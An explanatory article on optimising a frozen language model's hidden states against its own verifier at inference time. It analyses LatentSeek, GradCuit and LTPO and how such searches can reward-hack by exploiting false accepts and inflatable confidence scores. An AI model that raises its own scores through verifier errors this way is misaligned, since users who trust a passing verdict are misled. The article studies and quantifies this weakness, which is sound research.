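# Reward hacking when a frozen model's hidden states are optimised against its own verifier

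## What it means to optimise hidden states against a model's own verifier

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and the usual way to improve its answers is to change those weights through further training. Since 2025, several research groups have instead left the weights unchanged and, for each question, adjusted some of the intermediate numbers that the network computes while processing it. They don't have the right answer to check against, so they score each adjustment by asking the same network whether its answer is correct. They repeat the adjustment until the score is good enough or they reach a limit on the number of attempts.

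Optimising a model's hidden states against its own verifier is called latent optimisation, where "latent" refers to quantities inside the network. It has raised accuracy on several benchmarks, but it can also produce a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly.

### From text to hidden states and back

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 3.1. Within a block, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at each position, and a small network transforms the result. The vector at one position after one block is a hidden state. It typically holds a few thousand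 numbers, hardly any of which mean anything to a human reader individually. *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes the hidden states as tracing a path through a continuous space, from the input tokens to a probability for each possible next token.

That last stage is simple enough to write down. If *h* is the final hidden state at the latest position, and *w_v* is the vector of weights that the output layer holds for token *v*, then

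P(next token = *v*) = exp(*w_v* · *h*) / Σ_u exp(*w_u* · *h*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula, known as the softmax, turns one raw score per token into probabilities that add up to one. Decoding means picking a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the network again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token; sampling draws one at random in proportion to its probability. A small change in *h* shifts the probability of every token at once, and a larger one changes which token comes out on top. Everything the model writes afterwards then continues from a different beginning.

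In a frozen model, the lookup table, the blocks and the output layer keep their trained values, but the network computes hidden states afresh for each text and discards them afterwards. A method can therefore overwrite a few hidden states for one question and let the frozen blocks continue the computation from there, without affecting the next question.

### One question through the loop

*Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) set the pattern with a method named LatentSeek. The loop is easiest to follow in a later variant, which *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates on a school-level word problem. A merchant must choose between jewellery worth $5,000, expected to rise by 2.5% within the month, and electronic gadgets worth $8,000, expected to rise by 1.2%. The task is to find the largest profit the merchant can make. The jewellery would bring in $125 and the gadgets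 $96, so the right answer is $125.

The method first appends a fixed sentence to the question, asking the model to think step by step, and runs the lower half of the model's blocks over the text. The search may alter only the hidden states at the positions of that sentence. Before any of these states are changed, the model writes a first solution. It compares the final values of the two purchases instead of the profits, chooses the gadgets and answers $96.

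A program extracts the $96 and puts it in a new prompt to the same model, along with the question but not the reasoning. The model's task is now to judge whether the answer is correct, and it should preferably do so with checks such as substituting the answer back into the conditions rather than by solving the problem again. A verdict of True gives a reward of 0, and False gives −1. In this case the verdict was False; if it had been True, the loop would have returned $96 immediately.

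The method then works out how the probability of the rejected solution depends on the chosen hidden states, and moves them a small distance in the direction that makes that solution less likely. Because the verdict holds only a single bit of information, the update moves away from the rejected text but isn't directed towards $125. The model then writes a complete new solution from the altered states, with the same weights as before. This time it compares a profit of $125 with one of $96 and answers $125. The verifier prompt runs again, and the search ends if the verdict is True. Otherwise the method makes another update, up to a limit of ten. If the verifier still hasn't accepted a solution after ten updates, the method returns the last one anyway. Such long searches are unusual. Across their tests, Yu and colleagues count an average of 2.42 solutions per question, including the first.

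In symbols, write *c* for the question, *z* for the adjustable hidden states, *x* for a solution and *R* for the reward. The search looks for the *z* that maximises

*J*(*z*) = E[ *R*(*x*, *c*) ], with *x* drawn from π(*x* | *z*, *c*),

where π is the frozen model and E denotes an average over the solutions it might write. Whether *x* is in fact correct appears nowhere in this expression. Correctness enters only so far as *R* tracks it.

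Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the same amount of scoring. The model writes N separate answers, the verifier scores each, and the highest-scoring answer is returned. If the verifier gives only a True-or-False verdict, this means returning any answer that passes. Best-of-N only selects among texts that the unaltered model writes, whereas latent optimisation uses the score to change what the model writes next. Even selection alone is risky. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the risk to scores that approximate true quality only on typical answers. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest of many bids tends to be an overestimate. With more candidates, the top score is more likely to be the result of a scoring error.

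### Verifier errors and reward hacking

A verifier is whatever judges an answer. It can be a separate model, a program that runs tests, or, as in the loop above, the frozen model itself under a different prompt. *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) uses the frozen model's confidence, computed from its output probabilities, as the reward instead of a verdict. In each case the search maximises a proxy reward, which stands in for correctness because the correct answer isn't known when the question arrives.

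The verifier can err by passing a wrong answer (a false accept) or failing a right one (a false reject). The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false-reject rate is the share of right answers that fail. A false accept ends the search, so no later step can correct it. A false reject makes the search move away from a right answer, though it may still reach a right answer again.

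Reward hacking here means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, without a matching gain in correctness. This requires no intent. A search that stops at the first accepted answer will stop at a wrong one whenever the verifier accepts a wrong answer before a right one comes up. The table illustrates the possible outcomes with the merchant's question. The $221 is an invented wrong answer, the sum of the two profits.

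| First answer | Answer returned | Verifier errors on the way | Score | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $96, rejected | $125, accepted | none | rises | rises |
| $96, rejected | $221, accepted | a false accept | rises | stays the same |
| $125, rejected | $96, accepted | a false reject, then a false accept | rises | falls |

The method is meant to produce only the outcome in the first row. In the second row, the answer to the merchant problem is wrong before and after, so accuracy doesn't change, but a correct rejection has been replaced by a mistaken approval. The third row requires two verifier errors, at least when verdicts are True or False and the search stops at the first True. A graded score such as confidence removes that protection because it can nearly always go higher, so a search can abandon a right answer that the verifier never rejected. A right answer can also be lost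 without reward hacking. If the verifier rejects $125 and every later attempt, the loop returns the last attempt even though the score has not risen.

A benchmark with hundreds of questions mixes all of these cases. Average accuracy can rise even when some searches end in the second or third row, so a gain does not by itself rule out reward hacking.

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in what they count. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where they call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, when all randomised policies are allowed, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that standard too strict to be useful. They require instead that the proxy correlate with the true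 reward under some starting policy, and they define reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward below its starting level. That corresponds to the third row of the table, taken as an average. Khalaf and colleagues follow the whole course of the optimisation and say hacking starts at the point after which the proxy keeps rising while the true reward declines, so accuracy may still be above its starting value when hacking begins. The broader definition used here also counts the second row, because a user who relies on the verdict is misled there too.

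### The case for the method and the reason for concern

Latent optimisation is attractive mostly for practical reasons. It needs no training run and no labels, only the model and some extra computing time per question. Further training takes a lot of computation, usually needs questions with known answers, and can damage abilities the model already had. In the *GradCuit* tests, on five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and three benchmarks, average accuracy reached 64.5%, which is 6.6 points above ordinary step-by-step prompting. There is also a respectable argument for letting a model check itself, because checking can be easier than solving. For example, a verifier that substitutes a root back into an equation does not have to repeat the reasoning that produced the root.

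The network that grades the answer has the same weights as the network that wrote it, so a gap in knowledge that led to a wrong answer may well lead the model to accept that answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases and its ability to evaluate limit what their search can achieve. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the problem more widely, with 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving problems were more prone to accept wrong answers when they judged their own work or that of models from the same family. In pairs of different models, this error was also more common when the two models' solutions were more alike. A model is most like itself, but this comparison excluded models paired with themselves. All the answers came from ordinary sampling, so the results describe the verifier before any search optimises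 against it.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in a model's own reply or in the user's message. Across 14 open models, he found an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, a measure of how much less often a model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply. The loop's verifier sees the answer in a fresh prompt, much as if a user had submitted it, which should help it notice errors. But a fresh prompt cannot supply knowledge that the weights lack. When Tsui took errors that models had made by themselves and presented them as external input, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

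Much of what researchers know about reward hacking comes from training, where the reward changes the weights and a learned exploit affects every later question. In training from human feedback, for instance, optimising a learned reward too hard eventually produces nonsensical text, an example that Laidlaw and colleagues use to motivate their definition of reward hacking. Latent optimisation leaves the weights unchanged, so an exploit affects only one answer. But the search starts again with every question, and each search could end in a false accept. The exploit only has to work on the question at hand, while one learned in training has to work across many problems to survive. Developers can also test a trained model against known answers before they release it. Latent optimisation happens while a user is waiting, usually with no known answer for comparison.

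Only experiments can show how serious this is. It depends on how far the updates move the hidden states, how reliable the model's verdicts remain on the resulting answers, and how often a rising score accompanies wrong answers in practice. Experiments are also needed to test whether better scoring closes the gap, whether penalising moves far from the starting states helps, and whether stopping the search after a few steps keeps most of the gain while avoiding most of the harm. The published tests cover open models of roughly 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and questions about images, so they support conclusions only about models and tasks like these.

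## How the search changes the hidden states

Each round of the loop uses a judgement of the model's output to update thousands of numbers inside the network. Three published methods make these updates in different places. LatentSeek adjusts the final hidden states that produce the opening of the answer. GradCuit adjusts states halfway up the network, at the positions of a fixed sentence. Latent Thought Policy Optimization (LTPO), the method in *Thinking on the Fly*, adjusts extra input vectors that it appends to the question.

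| | LatentSeek | GradCuit | LTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted numbers | final-layer states for the first 5–20% of the answer | middle-layer states for a sentence of about a dozen tokens | 2 to 10 input vectors |
| Gradient runs through | the output layer | the upper half of the blocks and the output layer | no part of the network |
| Score | between −1 and 0 | −1 or 0 | a positive number |
| Learning rate | mostly 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.05 |
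| Update limit | 10 | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The learning rate sets how far one update moves the hidden states. The LatentSeek column gives the settings for GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. All three methods use the verifier's score as a plain number in the update, without calculating how the score would respond to a change in the hidden states. This limits what the search can learn from each score.

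### How a score becomes a gradient

A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each adjustable number increases. Backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule backwards through the network, which works as long as every step of the calculation is smooth. In a loop that judges finished answers, the model has to choose tokens before the verifier can run, and that step isn't smooth. A small change to a hidden state either leaves the text unchanged or swaps one token for another, so the verdict is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few points. The forum post *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients* describes the same obstacle in tracing a model's behaviour to its internal features, and uses the same workaround, the score-function gradient.

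The idea is to differentiate the average score over all the texts that the model might write, instead of the score of one text. Written out as a sum, the average is

*J*(*z*) = Σ_x π(*x* | *z*, *c*) *R*(*x*, *c*),

and *z* appears in only one of the two factors. A given text earns the same reward whatever states led to it; only its probability depends on *z*. Since the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm,

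∇_z *J*(*z*) = Σ_x *R*(*x*, *c*) ∇_z π(*x* | *z*, *c*) = E[ *R*(*x*, *c*) ∇_z log π(*x* | *z*, *c*) ].

A program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling texts from the model, scoring them, and weighting the gradient of each text's log-probability by its score. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It uses only the verifier's numerical scores, so the verifier can also be a test program or a prompt.

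Adding a constant *b* to every reward doesn't change the average gradient. The extra term is *b* times the gradient of Σ_x π(*x* | *z*, *c*), which is zero because the sum is always one. Scoring right and wrong answers as 0 and −1 therefore gives the same average gradient as scoring them 1 and 0. But the two scorings give different gradient estimates when the estimate uses a single text, as it does in both LatentSeek and GradCuit.

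### LatentSeek: away from the current tokens

LatentSeek starts from an ordinary step-by-step answer, written with greedy decoding. It stores the final hidden state at each position and keeps those for the opening stretch, typically the first fifth. If the answer's score does not clear a threshold, the method updates every stored state by

*z_t* ← *z_t* + η *R*(*x*, *c*) ∇ log π(*x_t* | *z_t*),

where η is the learning rate and *x_t* is the token that the model wrote at position *t*. The output layer turns each altered state into a token, and the model continues the text from the end of that stretch in the normal way. Then the model scores the complete new answer.

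Here the gradient passes through a single layer, so the softmax formula gives it exactly:

∇ log π(*x_t* | *z_t*) = *w*_{x_t} − Σ_u P(*u*) *w_u*.

The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the hidden state is that token's output-layer vector minus the probability-weighted average of the output-layer vectors for the whole vocabulary. Suppose that at one position in the merchant's solution the model gives "gadgets" a probability of 0.6, "jewellery" 0.3 and "both" 0.1, that it has just written "gadgets", and that the raw scores of the three tokens can move independently. With a reward *R* = −1 and a step size η = 1, the update lowers the raw score of "gadgets" by 0.4 and raises "jewellery" by 0.3 and "both" by 0.1. The new probabilities are about 0.438, 0.441 and 0.120, so greedy decoding now picks "jewellery". With *R* = −0.5, each change is half as large and "gadgets" remains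 the most likely token.

Li and colleagues keep all rewards between −1 and 0. The factor *R* is therefore never positive, so it changes the length of a gradient step but not its direction, which is away from the tokens just written. The log-probability of a token is a concave function of the hidden state that produces it, so a plain gradient step of any length makes that token less likely. An answer that scores −0.3 therefore pushes the states away from its own tokens, as does one that scores −0.9, even though the verifier rated the first much higher.

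Even the length of the step hardly depends on the score in practice. Li and colleagues use Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each coordinate's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. On the first update the size of the score cancels out, so every coordinate with a non-negligible gradient moves by about the learning rate, whether the score was −1 or −0.3. The learning rate is 0.03 for most models, but the published value is 10 in one setting with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the first update there moves each of these coordinates by roughly 10. Later updates blend the current gradient with earlier ones, and the scores matter only relative to one another, as weights in the blend. Halving every score would leave the path the same, although it could change when the search stops.

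With one text per update, the verifier mostly determines when the search stops. The direction of the update comes from the model's own token probabilities, not from the verdict, because the update favours the model's next most likely continuation. This makes it more informed than random noise. Li and colleagues similarly describe the search under their oracle reward, which is 0 for a right answer and −1 for any other, as "close to blind exploration". The algebra shows that most of that description also applies to the graded self-reward.

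It also bears on a control experiment in which they fixed the reward at −1 and accuracy fell by an average of 14.21 points. They write that they used a negative constant because a reward of zero or more would merely reinforce the current tokens and hinder exploration. They read the loss as evidence that the self-reward guides the optimisation. But a reward fixed at −1 also can't signal success, so the search continues past correct answers until it reaches its limit. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from removing guidance and how much from removing the signal to stop.

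Using several texts per update would let the score influence the update's direction. In *LatentWeave*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample at least two texts and subtract from each reward the average reward of the others, so the update moves towards the better texts and away from the worse ones. LatentSeek generates its single text by greedy decoding, although the score-function formula assumes a random sample. Li and colleagues found greedy decoding slightly better than sampling on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and suggest that a single random sample adds too much error to the estimate.

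The rule for a single text could also explain the states' paths. Li and colleagues plotted some of these paths in three dimensions and found that some zigzagged, some moved steadily in one direction, and others traced a V. In the example above, a second rejection would push the state away from "jewellery" and back towards "gadgets", producing a zigzag. A state whose token never changes would keep moving in roughly the same direction.

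The search can also garble the opening stretch of the text, because the output layer decodes each altered state separately and a token there does not adapt to a change in the token before it. One correct solution in the paper contains the phrase "down step two andLet". Li and colleagues limit the adjustable stretch partly because incoherent text can make the reward unreliable.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for treating the states as independent. They argue that if the update accounted for how later tokens depend on earlier ones, the optimisation would concentrate on the first state and explore less. They also draw an analogy with multi-prover interactive proofs, a model from complexity theory in which a verifier questions several provers who can't communicate with each other. Each hidden state corresponds to a prover that contributes one token, and they prove that limiting provers to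 one token each does not shrink the class of problems such a system can decide. They offer this result only as a heuristic, since it doesn't show whether gradient updates would find the right tokens. The definition of these proofs also requires that when a claim is false, no set of provers can get the verifier to accept it with a probability above one third. A language model's false-accept rate on ordinary answers can't establish that it meets this condition, because the condition also covers the unusual texts that a search might produce.

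### GradCuit: gradients from the whole answer

In LatentSeek, each state receives a gradient only from its own token, so a mistake in the last line of the solution affects the updates to earlier states only through the score. GradCuit places the adjustable states lower in the network, so every token in the answer contributes to the gradient of every state.

In the main experiments of Yu and colleagues, the adjustable states sit halfway up the network, after 16 of 32 blocks in LLaMA 3.1 8B. The search adds an offset to them, initially zero. When the verifier rejects an answer, the method feeds that answer back through the model as fixed input and records the log-probability of every token. The gradient for the state at position *i* of the sentence is then

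∇_{z_i} *J* = Σ_t *R*(*x*, *c*) ∇_{z_i} log π(*x_t* | *x*_{<t}, *z*, *c*),

where *x*_{<t} stands for the tokens before *x_t*. The sum runs over the whole answer. No term drops out in principle, because attention in the upper blocks lets each later position draw on all the adjusted states. Backpropagation follows the same connections in reverse. It does not pass through the choice of tokens or through the verifier, since the program treats both the text and the reward as constants.

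Yu and colleagues tested LLaMA 3.2 3B on three benchmarks and found that connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "then" contributed the largest gradients, ahead of numbers and final answers. They conclude that the adjusted states mainly influence how the model moves from one step of reasoning to the next. When they compared different depths in the same model, they got the best results by adjusting states between a quarter and half of the way up the layers.

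The verdict has even less influence on direction here than in LatentSeek. Because the loop stops at the first reward of 0, every update takes place at *R* = −1, including those that follow an answer from which the program can extract no result. GradCuit's software minimises the quantity

−*R* Σ_t log π(*x_t* | *x*_{<t}, *z*, *c*),

and with *R* = −1 this is just the log-probability of the rejected answer. Deleting the reward from the update formula would leave the search exactly as it is, provided that the stopping rule stayed in place.

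The update makes a particular wording less likely. It also lowers the probability of the correct arithmetic in the merchant's first solution, which showed that the gadgets would bring in $96. Probabilities add up to one, so whatever the rejected text loses is spread over all other texts, and the reward does not determine how. A differently worded solution that ends in $96 can therefore become more likely, as can one that ends in a new wrong number.

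A log-probability also has no lower limit, so this objective has no minimum where the search would settle. Yu and colleagues add no penalty on distance and no cap on the size of the gradient. The learning rate and the limit on the number of updates keep the movement small. Adam moves each coordinate by roughly 0.001 per update, so ten updates can shift it by about 0.01. Each step in their random-direction control has a total length of 0.001 across all coordinates. For a dozen states of several thousand numbers each, that is roughly 200 times shorter than the first Adam step, so the control differs in step length as well as direction.

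### LTPO: random probes around a nearly fixed centre

LTPO needs no gradient of the network at all. It appends a few placeholder tokens to the question and treats their input vectors, written *H*, as the adjustable numbers. In each round it draws random noise ε from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, separately for every coordinate, and runs the model once on the question with the disturbed vectors *H* + ε. It computes a confidence score *R* from the output probabilities before the model has written any of the answer. The update is

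*H* ← *H* + η *R* ε / σ².

This is also a score-function gradient, but the noise is sampled instead of the text. The factor ε/σ² is the gradient of the normal distribution's log-density with respect to its centre. The noise normally shrinks by a constant factor, often 0.9, after each round. The search takes little time because the model writes an answer only after the last round. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, 20 rounds took LLaMA 3.1 8B about 1.86 seconds per question.

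LTPO's score is always positive, so each update moves the centre *H* towards the latest probe *H* + ε, even when that probe scored badly. In LatentSeek, by contrast, every new gradient points away from the latest text. In both methods, the score affects only the length of the step. *Thinking on the Fly* reports scores of 6.375 and 4.781 for two solutions to one question. With equally long noise vectors, the step towards the higher-scoring one would be a third longer. Over a very large number of probes, the effect of the part of the score that they all share would cancel out, leaving a direction that raises the score. But LTPO uses at most 20 probes, in a space of up to ten vectors with several thousand coordinates each.

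The published settings show how little the centre moves. For LLaMA 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the learning rate is 0.01 and the noise starts at σ = 10. A typical noise value is about as large as σ, so with a score of about 6 the first step per coordinate is

η *R* / σ = 0.01 × 6 / 10 = 0.006.

The probe that produced this step was about 10 away in the same coordinate, more than 1,600 times the size of the step. The steps grow as the noise shrinks, because the formula divides by σ². But they point in mostly unrelated directions, so after 20 rounds with a decay factor of 0.9 they add up to a shift of only about 0.1 per coordinate. The noise in the final round is still about 1.4. *Thinking on the Fly* lists settings for 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and with a score of 6 the first step is at most 1.5% of the noise in all of them.

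The method's results therefore depend on which vectors it keeps. *Thinking on the Fly* compares the vectors from the last round with those that scored highest in any round, and finds that the highest-scoring ones consistently lead to more correct answers. The paper takes this as a sign that the search doesn't climb steadily. The step sizes suggest a simpler reading. The model scores only the probes, never the centre. If LTPO keeps the probe with the best score, it is in effect a Best-of-N search that uses confidence to choose among up to 20 random sets of input vectors. The paper's wording would also allow LTPO to keep the updated centre from the best round. It would then answer from vectors that are almost where they started, and the recorded score would belong to a different point.

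By a rough estimate, if the method keeps the best probe, selection accounts for nearly all of the rise in the score and gradient ascent for about a thousandth of it. The estimate assumes that the probes' scores have a standard deviation of 1, which is consistent with the gap between the two published scores, and that the score changes in proportion to the displacement. It ignores the shrinking of the noise. Under these assumptions, the best of 20 probes scores about 1.9 above the centre on average. A standard deviation of 1 at σ = 10 implies a gradient of length 0.1, and each update raises the centre's expected score by η times the square of that length, which comes to 0.002 over 20 updates.

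The theoretical analysis in the same paper models the search, in the limit of very small steps, as a smooth path of increasing average confidence and examines where that path ends. Twenty updates of the published size cover almost none of the path. The theorems may be right about what the update rule would do over a very long run, but the reported results come from searches that stop close to where they began.

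### What changes when the score itself is differentiated

*TTT-VLA* (2026) takes the other route, in robot control. A frozen model turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements, and the method adjusts only a latent prompt, a set of vectors that the model receives as additional input. It collects data from the robot's current surroundings, computes a proxy loss (a quantity to be lowered) and updates the prompt by

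*z* ← *z* − η ∇_z *L*_proxy.

Here the search uses the gradient of the objective itself. This gradient gives the proxy's rate of change along each coordinate of the hidden state, whereas a score-function update uses one number for the whole vector.

The advantage of a gradient step over a random one grows with the number of coordinates. In *d* dimensions, a step in a random direction typically changes a smooth score by only 1/√*d* as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. Ten of LTPO's vectors in LLaMA 3.1 8B contain 40,960 numbers, so the ratio is about 1 to 200. Taking the best of 20 random directions improves this to roughly 1 to 110. The gradient is both far more efficient and more dangerous because it points in the direction that raises the score fastest. If the score has errors that some combination of thousands of small changes can exploit, a single gradient calculation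 finds that combination, which random probes would be very unlikely to find.

*TTT-VLA* trains its policy on the proxy and the robot's actual task together, so that lowering the proxy later should also improve the movements. Prompting a language model to judge whether an answer is right involves no comparable training.

LatentSeek and GradCuit use backpropagation only to work out how to make a rejected text less likely. Their gradients contain no information about what would make the verifier output True, so a wrong answer that passes has to turn up among the few texts the search produces, much as it would in repeated sampling. Differentiating the verdict would first require a continuous substitute for the chosen tokens. ∇-Reasoner, which Meng and colleagues count among the predecessors of their method, uses the raw token scores as this substitute and optimises them under a reward and a likelihood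 term.

Ordinary backpropagation could compute the gradient of LTPO's confidence score, although *Thinking on the Fly* calls the score non-differentiable and gives this as the reason for using random probes. The score is an average of log-probabilities over the most likely tokens at each placeholder position, and no text is generated between the input vectors and the score. These log-probabilities vary smoothly with the input vectors, except at points where the set of most likely tokens changes. By the estimate above, a step along the gradient would raise confidence about a hundred times as much as the best of 20 random steps of equal length, as long as the score stays roughly linear over that distance. The estimate doesn't imply a matching gain in correctness.

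## How the model scores its own answers, and how the scores can be improved

The score is the search's only measure of correctness, so much depends on how a method computes it. LatentSeek and GradCuit ask the frozen model to judge an answer it has just written. Before the model writes an answer, LTPO measures how strongly its next-token predictions favour one token. LatentWeave, which Meng and colleagues developed for questions about images, adds the results of four separate checks. A fourth approach trains a small classifier to compute the score from the hidden states instead of the text.

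The papers on LatentSeek, GradCuit and LatentWeave do not report a false-accept rate. Other published figures are enough to calculate a minimum for LatentSeek and GradCuit.

### Verdicts from a prompt

The GradCuit verifier receives only the question and the final answer. Yu and colleagues let it write up to 8,192 tokens, two to four times the limit for the solution. It decodes greedily, so the same answer to the same question always gets the same verdict. Each question therefore has a fixed set of answers that pass, and a more persuasive solution can't add to that set.

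This verifier works best when an answer is easy to test. When the answer is a multiple-choice letter, the verifier has nothing to substitute back into the question's conditions. GPQA-Diamond, the benchmark on which the models in the paper scored lowest, consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. To judge a letter properly, the model would have to work out the answer again, which the prompt discourages, and with the same gaps in its knowledge.

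LatentSeek's self-reward is a single score built from four True-or-False prompts to the same model. The prompts ask whether the final answer is correct, whether the solution understood the question, whether the calculations are correct, and whether the solution states a clear final answer. Li and colleagues weight these checks 1:1:2:2 and scale the total to lie between −1 and 0, so the check on whether the final answer is correct has only a sixth of the weight. Its share falls to a ninth for LLaMA 3.1 8B in one of the GSM8K settings, where an extra reward for correct formatting has a weight of 3.

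A solution that fails only the answer check scores −1/6, or about −0.17. When Li and colleagues measured how accurate the self-reward was, they counted every score above −0.2 as a pass. A solution could therefore pass even though the model had judged its answer to be wrong.

The merchant's question shows how this could happen. The first solution calculated both purchases correctly and clearly stated an answer of $96, so it should pass the two checks that have double weight. If the verifier detects that $96 is wrong but not that the solution misread the question, the score is −0.17, a pass. The search would then stop at $96 if it uses the same cut-off as the measurement. The score drops to −0.33, a fail, only if the verifier detects both faults.

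### What one accuracy figure hides

Li and colleagues tested the self-reward on GSM8K by comparing its verdicts with the known answers. It was right in 77.2% of cases for the weakest of five models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and in 89.8% for the strongest, Qwen2.5 14B, with a mean of 82.7%. They included every solution the search produced along the way, so the figures cover some solutions generated from altered hidden states as well as ordinary first answers.

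Accuracy mixes the two kinds of error in proportions that depend on how many of the answers are right. If *p* is the share of right answers,

accuracy = *p* (1 − false-reject rate) + (1 − *p*) (1 − false-accept rate).

Two verifiers with the same accuracy can differ in whether they are safe to optimise against, because accuracy counts false accepts and false rejects alike. Suppose a verifier judges 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and makes 173 mistakes, for an accuracy of 82.7%. If all the mistakes are false accepts, it passes 173 of the 200 wrong answers, a false-accept rate of 86.5%. If all of them are false rejects, it passes no wrong answers and, unlike in the first case, would be safe to optimise against.

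High accuracy doesn't show that the verifier distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In the answer format used for this test, Qwen2.5 14B got 91.8% of the questions right at the first attempt, so a rule that passed every answer would have been 91.8% accurate on those attempts. The verifier's measured accuracy was 89.8%. Qwen2.5 1.5B got only 15.3% right, so a rule that rejected every answer would have been 84.7% accurate, compared with the verifier's 77.2%. Both rules would be useless in a search despite their accuracy. The comparison is loose, because the verifier's figures also include later attempts.

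How far a pass can be trusted also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose a verifier has a false-accept rate of 20% and a false-reject rate of 10%. If 80% of the answers it receives are right, about 5% of those it passes are wrong. If only 10% are right, as on a hard competition set, two-thirds of those it passes are wrong.

### A minimum for false accepts

A LatentSeek or GradCuit search ends either when an answer passes or after ten updates. Let *m* be the average number of updates per question. At most a share *m*/10 of the searches can have used all ten, because otherwise the average would be higher. The rest, at least 1 − *m*/10, ended on a pass. If the method's final accuracy is *a*, right answers can account for no more than *a* of those passes. At least

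1 − *m*/10 − *a*

of all questions must therefore have ended with a wrong answer that the verifier passed. The table applies this to the published averages, for solutions that give the final answer in a box. Each row covers five models, but the two papers use partly different ones.

| Method and benchmark | Updates per question | Searches ending on a pass, at least | Final accuracy | Questions ending on a false accept, at least |
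|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSeek, GSM8K | 0.73 | 92.7% | 83.3% | 9.4% |
| LatentSeek, MATH-500 | 1.62 | 83.8% | 64.6% | 19.2% |
| GradCuit, GSM8K | 0.83 | 91.7% | 88.8% | 2.9% |
| GradCuit, MATH-500 | 1.40 | 86.0% | 72.0% | 14.0% |
| GradCuit, GPQA-Diamond | 2.11 | 78.9% | 39.0% | 39.9% |

The models in the GradCuit tests answered 61% of GPQA-Diamond questions wrongly, and the verifier had marked at least about two-thirds of those wrong answers True. Qwen2.5 7B did worst. Its searches made only 0.79 updates on average, so the verifier must have accepted the final answer in at least 92.1% of them, but the model's accuracy was 38.4%. The verifier therefore accepted a wrong answer in more than half of the model's searches.

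The same figures give a minimum for the false-accept rate. Qwen2.5 7B wrote 1.79 answers per question on average. At least 0.38 of these were right, so at most 1.41 were wrong. Its verifier accepted at least 0.54 wrong answers per question, or at least 38% of the wrong answers it judged.

These figures are minimums, and the true numbers are probably higher. They include first answers that passed before any update, so they measure the verifier's reliability rather than the damage the search does. They also depend on each benchmark's automatic marking, which may count a right answer in an unexpected form as wrong. This could slightly inflate the MATH-500 figures but should hardly affect those for multiple-choice questions.

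A comparison method from Yu and colleagues also gives a minimum for the false-reject rate. The model writes an answer, the same verifier judges it, and the model revises it once if the verdict is False. A right answer can be lost only if the verifier rejects it. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, this procedure lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.6% to 38.4%, so the verifier must have rejected at least 24% of the right first answers. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell from 20.7% to 14.1%, so the false-reject rate was at least 32%.

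### Confidence before there is an answer

LTPO's score needs no verdict. At each placeholder position the frozen model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the method takes the *k* most probable ones. The confidence at that position is

*C* = −(1/*k*) Σ log *P*(*v*), summed over the *k* most probable tokens *v*,

and the reward is the average of *C* over all placeholders. Since the logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, *C* is high when most of the *k* tokens are very unlikely, which leaves the rest of the probability to one or a few leading tokens.

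Take *k* = 3 and probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With natural logarithms,

*C* = (0.02 + 4.61 + 4.61) / 3 = 3.08.

If the probabilities change to 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001,

*C* = (0.002 + 6.91 + 6.91) / 3 = 4.61.

The score has risen by half, although the leading token was almost certain both times and greedy decoding would still pick it. That token's contribution before averaging fell from 0.02 to 0.002, so the whole increase comes from two tokens that the model would almost never write.

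When one token dominates, *C* is close to the average gap between its raw score and those of all *k* candidates, counting zero for the leading token, and this average has no upper limit. With three candidates, lowering the raw scores of the two unlikely tokens by one more unit adds about two-thirds to *C*, whether the leading token's probability is 98% or 99.8%. A search can therefore keep raising the reward long after the choice of token is settled. The published settings mostly use *k* = 10, so nine of the ten terms come from tokens other than the leading one.

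The score also can't detect an error in the answer, because it is computed before there is any calculation or number to check. It can reflect general certainty, which may well accompany a right answer, but it can't distinguish justified certainty from certainty about a wrong answer. *Thinking on the Fly* acknowledges this limit and describes a case in which LTPO gave a wrong solution the higher score.

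*Thinking on the Fly* also tests whether the choice of *k* matters, using ASDiv-Aug, a set of elementary word problems. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, accuracy stayed between 88.63% and 89.11% as *k* went from 5 to 100. The paper presents this as evidence that the reward is robust, but accuracy would also stay flat if the score made no difference on this benchmark, and the same model reached 89.50% with unoptimised placeholders. The score may matter more on hard problems. On AIME 2024, this model solved 16.67% of the problems with optimisation and 10.00% with unoptimised placeholders, although the difference is only two problems out of 30.

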